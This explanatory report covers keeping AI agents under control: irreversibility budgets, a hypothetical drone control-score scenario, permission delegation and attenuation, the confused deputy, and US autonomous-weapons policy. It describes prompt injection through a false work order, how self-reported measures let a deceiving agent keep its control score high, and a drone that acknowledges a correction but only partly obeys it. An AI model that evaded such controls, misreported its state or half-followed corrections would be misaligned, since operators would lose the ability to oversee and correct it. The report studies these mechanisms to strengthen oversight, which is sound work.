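The pause comes later than the trading rule would allow. An agent that has used 4.9 of a budget of 5.0 may still take an action that scores 1, and pauses only when its total reaches 5.9. That last action could be the weapon release. The system can prevent this by adding an action's score to the total before the action takes place, and refusing the action if the new total exceeds the cap.

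*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company had a total exposure limit of $250,000. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. With checks only on single orders, exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A budget that refused any order that would overdraw it kept every run within the limit. A circuit breaker that stopped all buying once losses reached the limit did nearly as well if it received loss data instantly, but let exposure reach 2.2 times the limit if the data arrived late. Knight's staff also had late information, because they were watching a slow display of completed trades.

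Sahoo adds a collective budget for groups of agents, because many small totals can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, which would total 40, but the collective budget is 25. The drones reach the collective cap at 3.125 each if they use it evenly, but if five of them use their full 5.0, nothing is left for the other three.

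### The control score

Sahoo also wants to restrict agents gradually, before they reach a cap. Six measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well people control the drones, and the control score is the lowest of them. An average would let five good measures hide a bad one. The scenario gives these values:

| Measure | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents understand instructions as intended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
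| Corrections change behaviour as intended | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agents' beliefs match the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Share of irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Operator's picture of the agents is recent | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Share of drones responsive and following orders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Control score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

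The score sets one of five levels of autonomy. Software outside the agent is supposed to enforce the restrictions, so that the agent cannot avoid them by arguing. Because the remaining budget is one of the six measures, spending alone can determine the level, as the last column shows for a drone with a budget of 5.0.

| Control score | Level | What agents may do | Spending that forces it |
|---|---|---|---|
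| above 0.8 | Normal | continue the mission | none |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | continue, with more frequent checks | 1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | reversible actions only | more than 2.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | protect themselves and hold position; a person authorises each action | more than 3.0 |
| below 0.2 | Safe state | fixed safe behaviour, such as returning to base | more than 4.0 |

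The mission starts with a score of 0.92. At 23 minutes, an adversary feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones treat the target as real but the operator does not, so the score drops to 0.64 and the commander orders more frequent checks. At 28 minutes, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones may now take only reversible actions.

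At 33 minutes, the commander resets the stubborn drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from verified sources. The score recovers to 0.71. After a scheduled check at 45 minutes, the score is 0.86 and normal operations resume.

This recovery does not follow from Sahoo's formulas. At 33 minutes the budget measure is 0.71, so 1.45 of the 5.0 has been used. The amount used can never fall, and the score can never be higher than its lowest measure, so the score cannot reach 0.86 unless the commander renews or enlarges the budget. The framework lets commanders do that, but nobody does it in the story.

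The caps matter little because a drone that has spent more than 2.0 may take only reversible actions. Even if each of the eight drones reached exactly 2.0 and then took one last action with the maximum score, together they would have spent 24, still under the collective cap of 25. The restrictions would have stopped the formation before either cap did. Commanders who set a budget of 5.0 are therefore granting about 2.0 in practice.

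Sahoo blames the drop to 0.58 on the drone that half-ignored its order, but the lowest measure at that moment is the gap in beliefs. Without that measure, the score would have been 0.67 and the drones would have stayed at the Elevated level. The disobedience looks mild partly because Sahoo calculates the correction measure differently at 28 minutes. At the other times, it equals the fraction of the intended change that took place. At 28 minutes that fraction is 0.40, but Sahoo divides it by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67. The share of drones following orders also stays at 1.0, although one of the eight drones is plainly not following its order.

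Consistent arithmetic would fix these slips. A deeper problem is that the belief measure falls whenever agent and operator disagree, whichever of them is right, so it would have fallen even if the target had been real. An adversary could also exploit the measure to restrict the drones, since false data that fooled three of them led to restrictions on all eight. Sahoo recognises this danger and suggests varying the thresholds unpredictably and keeping them secret.

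### Problems with adding up scores

Nobody has tried Sahoo's framework on real agents, and Sahoo says the six measures still need calibrating. Even perfect calibration would not make the sum work for the two generator breakers, because no fixed pair of scores can show that the actions are harmless separately and dangerous together. Opening either breaker alone does no harm, so each should score 0, but then opening both also scores 0. If each scores 0.1 instead, the pair uses 0.2 of a budget of 5.0, and the agent continues.

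Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found a related weakness in the simulated purchases. The charges were based on the company normally recovering about 75% of an order's value. When the event that prompted the buying also cut recovery to 25%, real losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs under a budget that added up the charges, although the budget's own accounts showed no breach. They consider an additive cap like Sahoo's suitable where actions are few and people supervise them, but unsuitable for dense fleets of agents. The naval base, with one agent and an engineer on duty, is closer to the setting where such a cap might work.

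Somebody also has to set the scores, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that people can undo exactly, those that they can remedy at a cost, and those that nobody can remedy. At the base, examples of each might be reading a meter, opening a barracks breaker, ordering fuel that the supplier will take back for a fee, and cutting power to a patient's ventilator. The classes rank actions but don't give them scores, so somebody must still decide how many fuel orders should count as much as cutting power to one ventilator.

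Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would rather set charges too high than too low. In their simulation, charges at half the proper level let the company overdraw in 32% of runs without any warning, while charges at four times the proper level blocked nearly everything, which someone would notice. Their preference makes sense for purchasing but not for shedding load in a power cut, and Noyan's preference for withholding permissions is unsuitable there too.

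Several of Sahoo's measures also depend on what the agent reports. The belief measure uses the agent's reported confidence, the operator's picture of a drone comes from summaries the drone generates, and the agent itself keeps the running total of its irreversibility. An agent that deceives its operators, or has itself been deceived, could keep its score high. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, and Hossain and colleagues, avoid this by keeping the record in separate software, which logs the calls the agent makes regardless of how the agent describes them.

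### Scoring states instead of actions

The generator problem disappears if a program outside the agent checks what condition the base would be in after a command. Before a generator breaker opens, the program adds up the power of the generators that would remain connected and compares it with demand. Opening generator 1's breaker would leave 3 MW to meet a demand of 2.5 MW, so the command goes through. Opening generator 2's breaker would leave only 2 MW, so the program blocks the command. If the agent first disconnects the barracks, demand falls to 2 MW and the program can allow the same command, although an engineer might want a larger margin.

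Scoring states also handles actions that are later undone. In a daytime outage the agent keeps eight barracks breakers open, and might move the cuts to different buildings every two hours so that nobody is without power for long. Suppose each opening scores 0.1 and each closing 0. Every round then adds 0.8, and a budget of 5.0 runs out in the seventh round, twelve hours into the outage. The base is no worse off than at the start, with eight breakers open and the rest closed, so a score for the state would have stayed level throughout.

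Researchers have built versions of this for other settings. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a system that holds a map of an organisation's people, documents and permissions. It simulates each action on the map, checks whether the result would break a fixed rule, then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. It was right in 93.0% of benchmark cases, though its designers call the conditions favourable because the system had the relevant facts. About one error in every fourteen decisions would be far too many for a hospital's power supply, but the calculation for the generators is much simpler than applying an organisation's rules on documents.

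States can also be used to calculate the cost of undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) does this by planning a recovery from the states the action might lead to, and checks whether the recovery fits within a given budget. While the other generators can carry the load, one command is enough to undo the opening of generator 2's breaker. Once they have tripped, undoing it requires restarting the whole supply, and the cost has to account for the hospital's ten minutes on batteries.

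A state check is only as reliable as its meters and its model of the base. It must also keep running when the agent does nothing. At six in the morning, people in the barracks wake up and demand climbs past 3 MW while one generator is still disconnected. The agent has sent no command that could be checked, but the base is heading for an overload. Something has to detect this and shed load, and a simple relay could do it.

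Other harms do not show up in the state that the base measures. The program comparing generators with demand would not detect twenty fuel orders of 2,000 litres in a day, which together exceed the agent's limit of 24,000. For those, the commander needs a running total in litres, checked before each order goes out. A budget of irreversibility scores is then needed only for actions that have neither a meter nor a natural unit, such as messages to outsiders, and the scores for those actions will be the least reliable.

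## Passing authority from one agent to another

A running total of fuel orders works while a single agent places all of them. Suppose the commander lets the base's power agent order up to 24,000 litres a day, and the agent gives that same limit to two helper agents, one per supplier. Neither helper has a higher limit than the power agent had, but together they can order 48,000 litres a day, twice what the commander allowed.

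The power agent delegated authority when it let others use its right to order fuel. If it had only asked a helper to compare published fuel prices, it would have assigned a task without giving the helper authority over anything on the base. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal by three Google DeepMind researchers, likewise distinguishes splitting a job into parts from delegating it, which also passes on authority and responsibility for the outcome.

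Copying a credential passes on too much authority. A helper with a copy of the power agent's credential can operate 28 breakers as well as buy diesel, and the breaker controllers have no way to distinguish its commands from the power agent's. Impersonation hides the agent altogether. If the helper logs in to a supplier's website with the commander's password, the supplier's records will show that the commander placed the order. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate users, for example by operating a web browser as the user would. The paper recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent that acts.

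Developers use these shortcuts partly because of how OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol, works. It lets one online service use a person's data at another, as when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that there is a single step from one program to one service. An agent may act long after the person has left and call several services in a row. With unmodified OAuth, it either replays the user's token or holds a broad permanent key, and both make it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

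### Attenuation

The rule of attenuation has an exact form. Each grant has a set of permissions P, an expiry time T, and a number N of further hops it allows. A holder may delegate only if N is at least 1, and the recipient's grant must satisfy

P′ ⊆ P,  T′ ≤ T,  N′ ≤ N − 1.

Under the first condition, the recipient gets no permission that the giver lacks. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, requires this, recommends time limits, and makes a cap on the length of delegation chains optional.

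Suppose the power agent leaves the switching for a rewiring job to a maintenance agent, which has a testing agent confirm that the lines are dead. The chain has three hops:

| From | To | Permissions | Expires | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | power agent | operate 28 breakers, read all meters, order fuel | end of the month | 2 |
| Power agent | maintenance agent | operate 3 breakers, read their 3 line meters | 17:00 today | 1 |
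| Maintenance agent | testing agent | read 3 line meters | noon today | 0 |

An attacker who takes over the testing agent can check whether three barracks lines are live, but only until noon, and can do nothing else directly.

The hop count, which is the number of times a permission can be passed on, needs its own limit because an agent that uses a permission well may be a poor judge of who else should have it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "meta-permissions" to govern what each agent may pass on, and an outside verifier to approve the transfer when an agent cannot assess the recipient.

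The breaker controllers could ask a central server about every command, but a token can also carry its own limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "delegation capability tokens" based on existing designs, one of which is called a macaroon. In a macaroon system, the commander's server writes out the power agent's grant and computes a code c₀ from the text and a secret key K, which only the server and the breaker controllers know. To narrow the grant, the power agent adds a line such as "only breakers 17 to 19" and computes a new code from the old code and the new line. It then gives the maintenance agent the full text but only the latest code:

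c₀ = h(K, grant),  c₁ = h(c₀, first restriction),  c₂ = h(c₁, second restriction).

The function h is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The maintenance agent has c₁, so it can add a restriction and compute c₂ for the testing agent, but it cannot recover c₀, which it would need to remove its own restriction. A controller that receives a command starts from K, recomputes the codes in order, and accepts the command only if the last code matches and every restriction holds.

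*Intelligent AI Delegation* calls its own tokens "merely illustrative" and reports no tests, but some of the technology does exist. Zhou and Zhang list CAPMAS, a research system that uses macaroons to narrow the authority agents pass on. They also note that the emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other have only coarse limits on scope.

Attenuation does not solve the fuel problem, because the rule compares each recipient's limit with its giver's and does not add the recipients' limits together. Each helper's limit of 24,000 litres therefore satisfies it. The power agent could give each helper 12,000 litres, but this leaves part of the allowance unused if one supplier runs out. A shared counter is more flexible, but it must handle one request at a time. Otherwise, if 4,000 litres remain and both helpers check at the same moment, each will see 4,000 and order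 it. Zhou and Zhang mention that the guarantee of a system called Bounded Agents also assumes that it admits actions one at a time.

The hop count also cannot fully stop the testing agent from sharing its authority. Even with no hops left, the testing agent can give another agent an exact copy of its token. Designers can make the copy useless by tying the token to a secret key that only the testing agent holds and requiring a signature from that key with every request. But the testing agent can still read a meter at another agent's request and pass on the reading.

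### Showing outsiders whose agent it is

A fuel supplier that receives an order from a helper has no access to the base's records. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that such an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the permissions the action needs.

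The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and may list what it can and cannot do. The third is the delegation token, which the person signs. It refers to the other two, states the scope of the delegation, and should include an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the person has withdrawn it. A supplier that checks these tokens can reject an order for 30,000 litres, but it cannot see what the base has ordered from the other supplier, so the base still has to keep track of the total.

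A service can need information about an agent even when the agent's permissions are right. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

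South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as three particular breakers, from limits on tasks, such as "only for the rewiring". They rely mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. A person would describe the limits in plain words, a language model would translate the description into formal rules, and the person would check the rules before they took effect. The underlying identity protocols are widely used, but South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work. The translation may well be the weakest part, since Noyan's system often withheld a permission that a task needed. A person checking the rules might notice such an omission in a list of three breakers, but probably not in a list of several hundred files.

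Tokens show who may act, but the commander also needs to know what happened at the end of a chain of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that each agent check the work of the agent below it and send a signed report up the chain. The power agent would then rely on the maintenance agent's account of the testing agent, so it would need an independent reason to trust the maintenance agent's checks.

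### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The classic case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls it "a nearly true story".

Tymshare's customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

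The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler held permissions from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which to use. Hardy considered having it check for forbidden file names, but customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, and someone would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

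The same thing can happen at the base. During a daytime outage, the power agent has opened eight barracks breakers so that demand matches the 4 MW from the four generators. The maintenance agent, which has permission for only three barracks breakers, reads a false work order for urgent repairs to generator 2 and asks the power agent to disconnect it. The power agent has permission for the generator breakers, believes the request and opens generator 2's breaker. The other three generators cannot carry 4 MW, so they trip, and the hospital switches to its batteries.

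Attenuation held at every hop, and the maintenance agent's permissions never grew, but it could indirectly open a breaker that it had no permission to open. A check on the state of the base, such as one comparing generator capacity with demand, would have blocked this command, but not a request to disconnect a barracks building for no reason, since that puts no strain on the generators.

One remedy is to send the permission with the request. Hardy's version uses capabilities, which both identify a thing and permit its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses its own capability only for the statistics. At the base, the maintenance agent would have to attach a token for the breaker it is asking to have opened, and the power agent would present that token to the controller instead of its own. The maintenance agent has no token for generator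 2, so the request would fail.

Tymshare first tried a less thorough fix, a command that let a program choose which of its two sources of permission to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the command did not cover permissions for things other than files. Hardy's later operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout. Hardy warns that when a system adds capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined drawbacks sometimes outweigh the combined advantages. Most organisations that deploy agents today would be adding capabilities to older mechanisms.

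A simpler remedy allows the deputy to do only what both it and the requester are permitted to do. If the power agent has permission for 28 breakers and the maintenance agent for three of those, a request from the maintenance agent can affect only those three. This works with existing kinds of permission and needs only a reliable record of who is asking, which a token with two identities provides. But it can also block legitimate actions. Tymshare's customers presumably had no permission to write to the statistics file, so under this rule the compiler could not have recorded statistics while working for them. Similarly, the power agent could not record the switching operations it performs for the maintenance agent in a log that the maintenance agent is not permitted to edit.

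Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, as another form of the confused deputy, because the agent uses the user's authority to follow an outsider's instructions. Both remedies are weaker against it. If the false work order had told the maintenance agent to close one of its own three breakers while the electrician was at work, the agent could have attached a genuine token, and a rule based on both parties' permissions would have allowed the command. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each check to cover where the information behind an action came from, as well as who delegated the authority. For example, the base could refuse any breaker command based on a contractor's document until the duty engineer confirms it.

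### Whether a permission can leak

Before starting a group of agents, the commander might want to know whether any of them could ever get permission to operate a hospital breaker. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general procedure can answer every question of this kind.

Their model is a table. Each row stands for a person or program, each column for something they might act on, and each cell lists the rights the first has over the second. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. For example, a command at the base might give agent Y the right to operate breaker B if agent X supervises Y and may operate B. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it was not before. Any sequence the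 rules allow counts, regardless of what the agents want or how likely they are to cooperate.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Rothstein (2005) outlines this approach in a lecture, *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*. Each row of the table represents one square of the tape, and the rights in that row record the symbol written there. The commands copy the machine's steps, and creating a row extends the tape. One right appears only if the machine halts. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore tell whether any program will halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

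The result covers all possible sets of commands at once, so it does not prevent anyone from analysing a particular system. It also assumes that agents can create new rows without limit. If nobody can create anything, the table has a fixed size and finitely many possible states, so a computer could in principle check them all, though there may be too many in practice. A computer can also always determine whether a leak is possible when each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the 1976 proof about these simpler systems and supplied a corrected proof, but the error does not affect the general result.

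Another decidable model from the 1970s, take-grant, replaces the free choice of commands with a few fixed rules on a graph. An agent with a "take" link to another can take any right the other holds, and an agent with a "grant" link can give the other any right it holds. Agents can also create new agents, but a new agent is linked only to its creator, so creation never connects separate parts of the graph. In the simplest version, where every point in the graph is an active agent, a right can reach an agent exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects that agent to a holder of the right. The links can point either way, because cooperating agents can use a newly created agent to pass rights against the direction of a link. A program can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

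Strict attenuation makes the commander's question even easier to answer. The power agent has no permission for a hospital breaker, so a chain of delegations that starts with it can't give any agent that permission, however many agents join. Strict attenuation limits permissions but not reach, as the case of generator 2 shows.

### Least autonomy

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to assess what agents can do through one another. Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what Parisel calls gatekeeping, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others, and composition, where an agent has reach through other agents.

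Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, such as a queue of work orders. Agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, since even a helper that only answers questions can put misleading text in its answers. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent reachable from it along the arrows, may do. The helper that compares fuel prices has no permission for any breaker, but if its link to the power agent counts, its effective autonomy includes 28 breakers. This is deliberately a worst case, because the power agent will not follow every instruction that appears in a price list.

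If every link counted, nearly all agents in an organisation would be connected, so Parisel keeps only links between permissions that are far apart in the organisation. The organisation is a tree of divisions, departments and resources. If the smallest unit that contains both resource *a* and resource *b* is D levels below the top, the distance between them is

d(*a*, *b*) = F / 2^(2D + 1),

where F runs from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the more sensitive of the two is. Each extra level that they share divides the distance by four, apart from any difference in F. A link counts if the largest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents reaches a threshold θ, which the organisation chooses.

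A system has least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a limit τ.
- The organisation has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No agent can influence another whose access it approves, or one that approves its own access, and no chain of arrows combines areas that must stay separate.

In Parisel's worked example, an invented company sets θ at 0.21875 and τ at 0.5. One agent puts evidence in a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether the first may access a restricted release. The largest distance between the first agent's outputs and the second's inputs is between a finance resource and an engineering resource, which share a division one level below the top. With F at 1.75, that distance is 1.75 / 8 = 0.21875, which equals θ and is just enough for an arrow. It is also well below τ, so neither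 agent has too wide a range of permissions. But the first agent can influence a decision about its own access, so the pair fails the third condition.

The distance formula works less well for electricity. Suppose the tree runs from the base to the electrical system, the switch room and then individual breakers. One agent controls only barracks breakers and another only generator breakers, and they can message each other. All their breakers share the switch room, two levels below the top, so the distance is at most 2 / 32 = 0.0625. With θ at 0.21875 there would be no arrow between the agents, although together they can overload the generators and cut off the hospital. A lower θ would add the missing arrow, but also many unimportant ones between different departments.

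Parisel leaves physical safety and availability to future work. The theory also ignores the order of actions and treats reading a resource and destroying it as equally far from everything else. Parisel gives a full algorithm but reports no test on a real system, and intends a positive result as a reason to review the design. The arrows are probably more useful for that review than the distances. A designer who drew them for the base would see that the maintenance agent can influence the power agent, and could then decide which requests the power agent should accept.

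### When a specialist needs more access than its delegator has

Strict attenuation seems to rule out some sensible arrangements. Suppose generator 3 fails to start during an outage, and the power agent assigns a specialist agent to find out why. The specialist needs permission to read the engine's service computer, but the power agent cannot pass on that permission because it does not have it.

The commander could give the power agent access to the service computer just so that it can delegate that access. But if designers did this for every specialist, the agents at the top of each chain would accumulate the permissions of every agent below them, and an attacker who took over the power agent would get all the permissions it had accumulated.

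A better solution is for the commander to grant the access directly to the specialist, if the law allows the commander to grant it. The power agent passes on the access it has, such as to the generator's recent meter readings, and the specialist holds two grants from two sources. Attenuation still holds, because each permission has come down a chain from someone entitled to grant it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a mechanism that could support this, in which an agent at certain points in a long chain must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for an updated grant of authority. An AI agent cannot accept liability for a blackout at a military hospital, so at the base it would have to ask the human principal.

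Like Hardy's compiler, the specialist now has permissions from two sources. If the service computer can also stop engines, the power agent, or someone who deceives it, might get the specialist to stop the wrong one. A rule that allows only what both agents may do would prevent this, but it would also block the diagnosis, because the power agent is not allowed to read the service computer. The commander therefore has to define an exception in the grant. Under this exception, the power agent may ask for a diagnosis of generator 3. The specialist may read that engine's data and report only what is wrong, but may not send the engine commands. This extends what the power agent can do through the specialist, but by a known amount.

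Sometimes the two agents have no common principal. If the manufacturer runs the specialist, the commander can grant access to the engine, but only the manufacturer can grant access to its database of known faults. Each also needs a way to verify the other's agent, and South and colleagues intend their tokens to provide one.

Asking the commander also takes time. With three generators running, the power agent can leave more of the barracks without power while it waits. If only one is running, a half-hour wait may be too long for the hospital or the radar. The commander would have to issue the specialist's grant for that case in advance, and limit it to reading engine data while both grid breakers are open.

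## Decisions reserved to people

When only one of the naval base's generators starts in a power cut, the duty engineer decides whether it supplies the hospital or the radar. The agent could decide faster, and the limits on permissions, totals and delegation give no clear reason to stop it, since either the hospital or the radar will lose power whoever decides. If the decision is still reserved to a person, the reason must be something other than how much damage the agent could do.

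### The argument and its weak points

The argument for reserving decisions to people is most fully developed for weapons. It rests on three premises: lawful force requires judgment about context, someone must be answerable for using it, and nobody is answerable without real control. If all three are true, decisions to use force belong to people who control the result.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures whether harm is excessive. The Red Cross also worries that autonomous weapons cannot tell wounded or surrendering soldiers from those still fighting, as Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports.

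One objection to reserving decisions to people because machines misjudge context is that context is sometimes simple, as when a missile flies towards a warship on the open sea. Another is that people misjudge context too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. If accuracy is all that matters, fewer decisions should be reserved to people as machines improve.

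Some defenders of reserving decisions to people argue from ethics rather than accuracy. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, sees "a fundamental ethical concern" in letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies. Better sensors would not remove this concern, because it applies even to a very accurate machine. Opponents reply that a civilian has little reason to prefer a human attacker to a more accurate machine.

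The second premise is about blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, because the programmer did not foresee it, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The usual objection is that the commander is responsible for choosing the weapon, as with an artillery shell. But a commander knows roughly where a shell will land, so the comparison is weaker for a weapon that picks its own targets over a wide area.

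One objection to the third premise is that the law often makes people pay for things they could not control. For example, an employer may owe compensation for an employee's carelessness. Criminal guilt usually requires more, such as intent or recklessness, and punishing a commander for something no commander could have prevented does little to stop it from happening again. But a commander who sets the area, the hour and the kind of target in advance has controlled what follows, provided the weapon stays within those limits.

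The argument therefore shows that a person must make a decision specific enough to foresee its consequences, and that the machine must not widen that decision afterwards. This is weaker than the conclusion its defenders sometimes draw, that a person must approve every shot. The choice at the base fits the weaker conclusion quite well. It depends on who is in surgery and whether the commander expects an attack, neither of which appears in the meter readings, and the patients' families could reasonably demand an explanation from whoever made the choice.

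### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on the subject is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | operator | depends on the weapon; some are "fire and forget" |
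| Operator-supervised autonomous | weapon | intervene and stop the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous | weapon | possibly nothing |

Writers outside the Pentagon more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that these terms only roughly match the first two classes.

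An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as one model of tank. Just Security's article tests this definition on a drone swarm sent against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm searches the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm selected them.

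The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings.

This rule does not require a person in the loop. A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe current practice, but the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

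The directive's limits on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete an engagement within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This resembles a lease, which expires unless someone renews it. But the directive sets no maximum period or area, so ten minutes over one valley and thirty days over a province could both comply, although a commander could foresee much less in the second case.

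Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

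Such review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles, or for systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

The 2023 directive gives surprisingly little attention to lost communications. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets for themselves if the communications link failed. The 2023 text mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure. The old rule arguably survives in the definitions, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails counts as autonomous and needs the approval required for autonomous weapons. A supervised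 weapon, though, loses its supervisor when the link fails. The directive requires designers to minimise the consequences of failure, but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". Designers and reviewers must therefore decide whether a supervised weapon holds fire after losing its link.

Some decisions are reserved to people only by rules that the system itself does not enforce. According to Just Security, some weapons could run fully autonomously but operate as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". The technical permissions of such a weapon exceed its authority. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. That limit is firmer if the drone's software enforces it than if only the operating manual does.

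The directive also covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles, so it does not apply to the agent at the naval base, even when that agent cuts power to a radar. Just Security's article raises the same problem for agents that plan operations and propose targets, since much of the judgment may happen before anyone aims a weapon.

### The overdue update and the Senate's bill

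In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. As of early December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

The Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Systems would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, provide a fail-safe return to manual control, send operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill bars AI from deciding to launch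 a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so it is clearly not meant to slow autonomous weapons in general.

None of this is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46. Eight days later the House passed its own version, 216 to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills would expire unless Congress enacted one by 3 January 2027. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the bill's support for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command was still uncertain.

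A statute would matter because existing guidance is fairly easy to neglect. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding instructions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but a supervisor who receives no monitoring data has little information to act on.

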